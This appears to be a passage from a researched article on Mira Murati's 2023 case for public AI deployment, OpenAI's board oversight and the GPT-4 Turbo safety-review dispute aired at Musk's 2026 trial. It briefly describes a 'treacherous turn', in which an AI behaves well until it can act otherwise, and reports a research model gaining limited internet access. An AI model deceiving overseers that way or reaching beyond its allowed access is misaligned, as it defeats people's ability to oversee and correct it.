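Three of those outside directors testified in 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, which accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the nonprofit's mission. Toner testified by video that she found out from screenshots on Twitter. She was used to the board being poorly informed, so she was not surprised, and she concluded that Altman was not motivated to help it do its job, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026).

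Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, said the whole board had "voiced extreme concern" about a launch of that size without any communication. It was the first concern about Altman that she raised internally. Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, as Khaleej Times reported. Robertson and colleagues noticed that her answers in court often differed slightly from her earlier deposition.

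Tasha McCauley, who served on the board from 2018 to 2023, testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, Piedmont Exedra reported. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists Altman's failure to tell the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT among the directors' complaints.

OpenAI's main reply came in 2024 from Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board after Toner and McCauley left. They rejected the former directors' account in general. The Decoder reported that, on ChatGPT, they argued the launch had been minor because it was a research project and the model behind it had been available for eight months. They did not say that the board had known about the launch. Altman's testimony was vaguer. Lopatto and Field (2026) quote him as feeling bad about "the misunderstandings" with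 the board, without a specific explanation for ChatGPT. The court dismissed Musk's claims after the jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the outcome did not depend on who had told the board about ChatGPT.

The outside directors probably did not know about the release in advance. Toner and McCauley had voted to dismiss Altman, which gives them a reason to stress his failings, but their account matches Zilis's, and OpenAI's reply makes most sense if their account is true.

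How serious it was to leave the board out depends on what management could have foreseen. If Altman expected 50,000 people to try a new version of an existing model, the omission was careless but understandable. This defence is weakened by the fact that OpenAI had put no limit on the number of users. Part of the board's job was to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong, which it couldn't do without knowing about the launch.

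No one blames Murati in this testimony. She was not a director, and the former board members complained about Altman, who as chief executive was responsible for keeping them informed. There is no evidence that anyone asked her to tell the board, or that she knew the outside directors had not heard.

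## Public deployment as a safety method, and the pressure of business

Throughout 2023 Murati argued that releasing models to the public was part of making them safe. She made the case in pieces, in answers to interviewers, but it amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. Laboratory tests miss failures, so a model needs "contact with reality".
2. A company can keep that contact "controlled and low risk".
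3. Feedback from users makes later models more useful and better aligned with what people want.
4. OpenAI's incentives let it resist a "race to the bottom on safety".

Incentives matter most because OpenAI earned money from the same releases it was learning from. Someone had to be willing to hold back a profitable launch that wasn't ready.

### What laboratory tests miss

"It's not enough to build this technology in a vacuum in a lab," Murati said in the Associated Press interview reprinted by SecurityWeek. She said outside users would show OpenAI a model's weaknesses and "breakage points." She had told TIME that opening a system to people from many backgrounds was bound to bring good and bad surprises.

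A general-purpose model has more uses than any test team can list, and OpenAI's own history supports her view. Early DALL-E 2 users reported biased images, which led to a fix, and hardly anyone at the company foresaw how many people would use ChatGPT.

But the public shouldn't have to find failures that better tests would have caught. OpenAI found in its own experiments that filtering had nearly removed women from an image model's pictures of chief executives. A company that expects to learn from a release also has a reason to stop testing early. One outsider who red-teamed GPT-4 recalled, in Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, that the project had only about 30 participants, half of them engaged, and "wasn't up to par".

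Murati could answer that testing by even several hundred diligent people would not resemble a month of public use. She would probably be right, and she never proposed skipping the tests. Her argument supports releasing a model after good testing, but it doesn't establish how much testing is enough.

### Whether the risk stays low

Murati's condition that contact with reality should be "controlled and low risk" conflicts somewhat with her reason for wanting that contact. If laboratory tests miss important failures, a company can't be sure before release that the risk is low. She came close to conceding this when she told Robison and Lev-Ram that it was hard to predict new capabilities with confidence and to "get ahead of some of the deployment risks".

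Limited release is the natural solution, and OpenAI roughly took that approach with DALL-E 2. With ChatGPT, it kept control of the model but didn't control how many people were exposed to it.

Murati also thought people used these systems sensibly. In the Financial Times profile reposted by Today in the Markets, she called them assistive tools and said "we don't rely on them blindly". She gave no evidence for this, and over-reliance was the hazard that most worried the Codex researchers.

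OpenAI could not control how its rivals reacted. TIME reported that Google issued a "code red" because it feared for its search business, and the Financial Times credited ChatGPT with leading technology giants to rush out their own chatbots. So a release that is fairly harmless in itself can still raise the overall risk by making other companies hurry.

### What users' feedback can fix

Murati told the Financial Times that ChatGPT let OpenAI "reach people directly and gather feedback and make our models more aligned, more helpful". OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make these improvements.

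Her second reason for thinking that usefulness and safety go together was that some of the work that makes a model more capable also makes it easier to control. In her view, a model that understands a vague or high-level instruction can be trained to follow it, but one that doesn't understand the goal is "much harder to align".

A helpful answer isn't always an aligned one, though. Someone who asks for a convincing phishing message and gets one will be satisfied, but the person who loses money to it doesn't rate the answer. OpenAI can partly make up for this by monitoring for misuse, as it did with DALL-E 2, and it can only observe real misuse once people are using the system.

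User feedback is least useful against the danger Murati considered most serious. She distinguished ordinary misuse from a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is in a position to do otherwise. Users would have no bad behaviour to report before the turn. Murati told Robison and Lev-Ram that there was a small chance of AI ending civilisation, and that OpenAI's Superalignment team was working to keep AI systems in line with human values, with "a ton of compute power".

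Jan Leike, who led that team, later said it had to fight for computing resources, according to The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts*. OpenAI shut the team down in 2024.

### Competition and OpenAI's incentives

When Robison and Lev-Ram asked about the arms race that followed ChatGPT, Murati said its downside was "a race to the bottom on safety" and that every company had to commit to resisting the pressure. She didn't think competition was bad in itself, since it could speed progress and improve products. But she thought it would be a huge problem if competition became companies' main motivation and they lost sight of the risks. She was confident that OpenAI had "the right incentives", even with investors expecting a return.

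Murati's confidence came from OpenAI's capped-profit structure. She told the Associated Press that OpenAI had designed it so that the company would still serve the nonprofit's mission after taking investors' money.

The cap on investors' returns did little to restrain everyday decisions. A first-round investor who had put in $10 million would reach the limit only after earning $1 billion, and until then would have the same incentives as any other investor. The cap would matter only if OpenAI one day became extremely profitable. The nonprofit board's control was a better safeguard, but the board could only restrain launches it knew about, and its outside members probably did not know about ChatGPT before its launch.

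Murati had described the commercial pressure herself, in a list of complaints dated 30 September 2022 that she apparently gave to Altman. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that she wrote that the company's most-cited goal was $100 million in revenue. By her account, Altman's position was that "it didn't matter how we got to this number". She also complained that OpenAI talked about focus but in practice tried to "do-everything and do it fast". Her complaints were about management and did not mention safety, but they are hard to reconcile with the confidence she expressed a year later.

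### OpenAI's business after ChatGPT

The $100 million goal was about three and a half times OpenAI's 2022 revenue, which the Financial Times put at $28 million and Fortune at just under $30 million, citing documents from an investment round.

Soon after ChatGPT's release, Microsoft agreed to invest an estimated $10 billion in OpenAI, which by February 2023 had 375 employees and was worth roughly $30 billion. OpenAI needed the money. By one set of estimates, running ChatGPT for 10 million monthly users cost $1 million a day, which adds up to 13 times OpenAI's 2022 revenue over a year. Altman said OpenAI was on track to be the most capital-intensive start-up in Silicon Valley's history.

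Before ChatGPT, OpenAI mainly sold access to its models through the API. By mid-2023 it had three channels:

| Channel | How it reached people | What it meant for control |
|---|---|---|
| API | Companies such as Snap and Khan Academy built OpenAI's models into their own products | OpenAI could cut off a customer |
| ChatGPT | The public used it directly, free or by subscription | OpenAI received feedback first-hand |
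| Microsoft | Microsoft put the models into its own software, including Office | Microsoft also made decisions about release |

Murati told the Financial Times that ChatGPT had expanded OpenAI's deployment strategy by giving the company a direct relationship with users. Her team was preparing a business subscription and had launched plugins, which let ChatGPT browse the web or order groceries. OpenAI had projected revenue of $200 million for 2023, but by October Fortune was reporting that the company was on track for more than $1 billion.

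OpenAI's valuation had reached $852 billion by May 2026, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. In October 2025 the company had completed its conversion from a capped-profit structure into a more conventional for-profit company, as Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) notes. Investors' returns are no longer capped, though a charitable arm still exists. Murati had left a year before the conversion and can't be blamed for it, but it undercuts her argument, because OpenAI was able to replace the structure she had offered as a safeguard.

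### Regulation and the pause letter

Murati wanted governments to help regulate AI. When TIME asked in February 2023 whether it was too early for policymakers to get involved, she said, "It's not too early." She called OpenAI "a small group of people" that needed far more input from governments and others. Later that year she told Fortune that rules should cover models with dangerous capabilities, and compared the technology's likely effect on international politics to that of nuclear weapons. Regulation would also have helped with the race she feared, since a company loses less by being careful when its rivals must be careful too.

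An open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause on building models more powerful than GPT-4. Murati told the Associated Press that some of the risks it raised were "completely valid", but that signing a letter was not an effective way to build safety mechanisms or coordinate companies. She also said some of the letter's statements about GPT-4 and GPT-5 were untrue. She said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. She also said it had not rushed GPT-4, having spent six months entirely on "safe development and deployment".

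If OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 for six months, it was already doing something close to what the letter asked, though it wasn't willing to promise it.

The six months of safety work on GPT-4 are also less reassuring than they sound, because the figure doesn't measure the quality of the work. The red-teamer's complaint about disengaged testers concerns the same model. Murati said OpenAI had given GPT-4 "a very coordinated and slow rollout", but a version of it had reached users in India before OpenAI's own reviewers had evaluated it.

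### The deployment safety board

Those reviewers made up OpenAI's internal deployment safety board, which reviewed new models before release and could approve or refuse individual changes to a model. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The committee was probably the deployment safety board, since accounts of the Indian release mention one or the other.

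Murati told Fortune that a company had to "institutionalize and operationalize" its safety work, which "can't just be policies and ideas", and a board of this kind is a good way to do that. But it works only if people submit their models to it, and Microsoft didn't do that in India. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified about this in the case. She said that the model itself posed no huge risk but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful.

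### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

On 6 May 2026, the court heard about a second attempt to bypass the deployment safety board, when Musk's lawyers played Murati's video deposition. Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that she testified Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she said no.

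Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing". She then made sure the model went through the board. This is one of the few documented cases in which Murati personally affected how OpenAI released a model.

The model was GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* names the model and records questions about a memo Sutskever sent to the independent directors that autumn. In one section, he accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion.

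Other accounts confuse the details. McCauley, the former director, also named GPT-4 Turbo, but *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports her as saying that the false claim concerned its launch in India. She or the reporter probably merged two incidents, because Campbell's testimony links the Indian release to GPT-4. The Decoder, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says Altman misinformed the board about GPT-4 Turbo, whereas Murati testified that he misinformed her. Her account is better evidence on that point, since she was in the conversation.

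On 12 May, Altman responded in general terms to testimony portraying him as dishonest. He testified that he disagreed with it and said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court* (2026) reported that his lawyers objected in a legal brief to the way Musk's side had questioned him.

OpenAI's lawyer had made a more specific challenge when she questioned Sutskever in October 2025. He confirmed that all the screenshots in that part of the memo came from Murati and that he had never spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or whether Altman had supported or opposed it. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

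This weakens Sutskever as a witness but not Murati, who did speak to Kwon and testified under oath. The memo also shows that she was making the accusation in 2023, before she ran a rival company. The accusation still rests on one person's account of two conversations. Murati's evidence indicates that the statement was false, but it is harder to establish whether Altman knew that, because he could have misunderstood the legal advice.

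On 18 May a nine-person advisory jury found, after about two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed his claims, and the jury did not rule on their merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

### Why Murati still backed Altman

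Altman's dismissal in November 2023 tested the other half of the structure Murati had relied on, the nonprofit board's power over the company. When the directors removed him, they had the GPT-4 Turbo accusation and Murati's screenshots. Within days, more than 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, with Murati's name first, and the board gave way.

She testified that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related", and that she wanted him to stay as chief executive because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". These positions are compatible, since someone can think that an executive gave a false account of a safety review, correct the problem, and still believe that firing him would do more harm. But the episode showed that the board could not remove a chief executive against the wishes of the staff and Microsoft, so its control was a weaker safeguard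 than its formal powers suggested.

A law firm's review for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the old directors had been free to dismiss Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). Two months later, while Murati was still chief technology officer, OpenAI released GPT-4o. The Decoder mentions reports that the company had rushed the model's safety testing.

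### Since leaving OpenAI

Murati now runs Thinking Machines Lab, which is developing what it calls interaction models, AI systems that take in sound and text together instead of waiting for a typed prompt. On 4 June 2026, she gave Bloomberg her first major interview since leaving OpenAI. The News International's *Former OpenAI CTO returns after 18 months with warning for AI industry* (2026) lists AI governance among the risks she addressed.

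She also defended what she did in 2023. According to a Chinese report of the interview, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), she said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly, and that she had always been clear that her task was to restore order and keep the work going. McCauley drew a different lesson from the same events, telling the court that leaving such decisions to one chief executive was "very suboptimal" when the public good was at stake, and that governments should regulate advanced AI more strongly.

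OpenAI has since made its internal reviews stricter. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes rules requiring a model to pass a review before employees can use it, as well as before its public release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Murati's 2023 argument was mostly about what a company learns after release, but some failures now happen before release. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet while still a research model.

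The company still runs these reviews itself. In October 2026 it defended firing three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", while the researchers accused it of putting corporate interests before safety (Scripps News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI laboratories alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The public heard Murati's sworn account of the GPT-4 Turbo review only because Musk sued.
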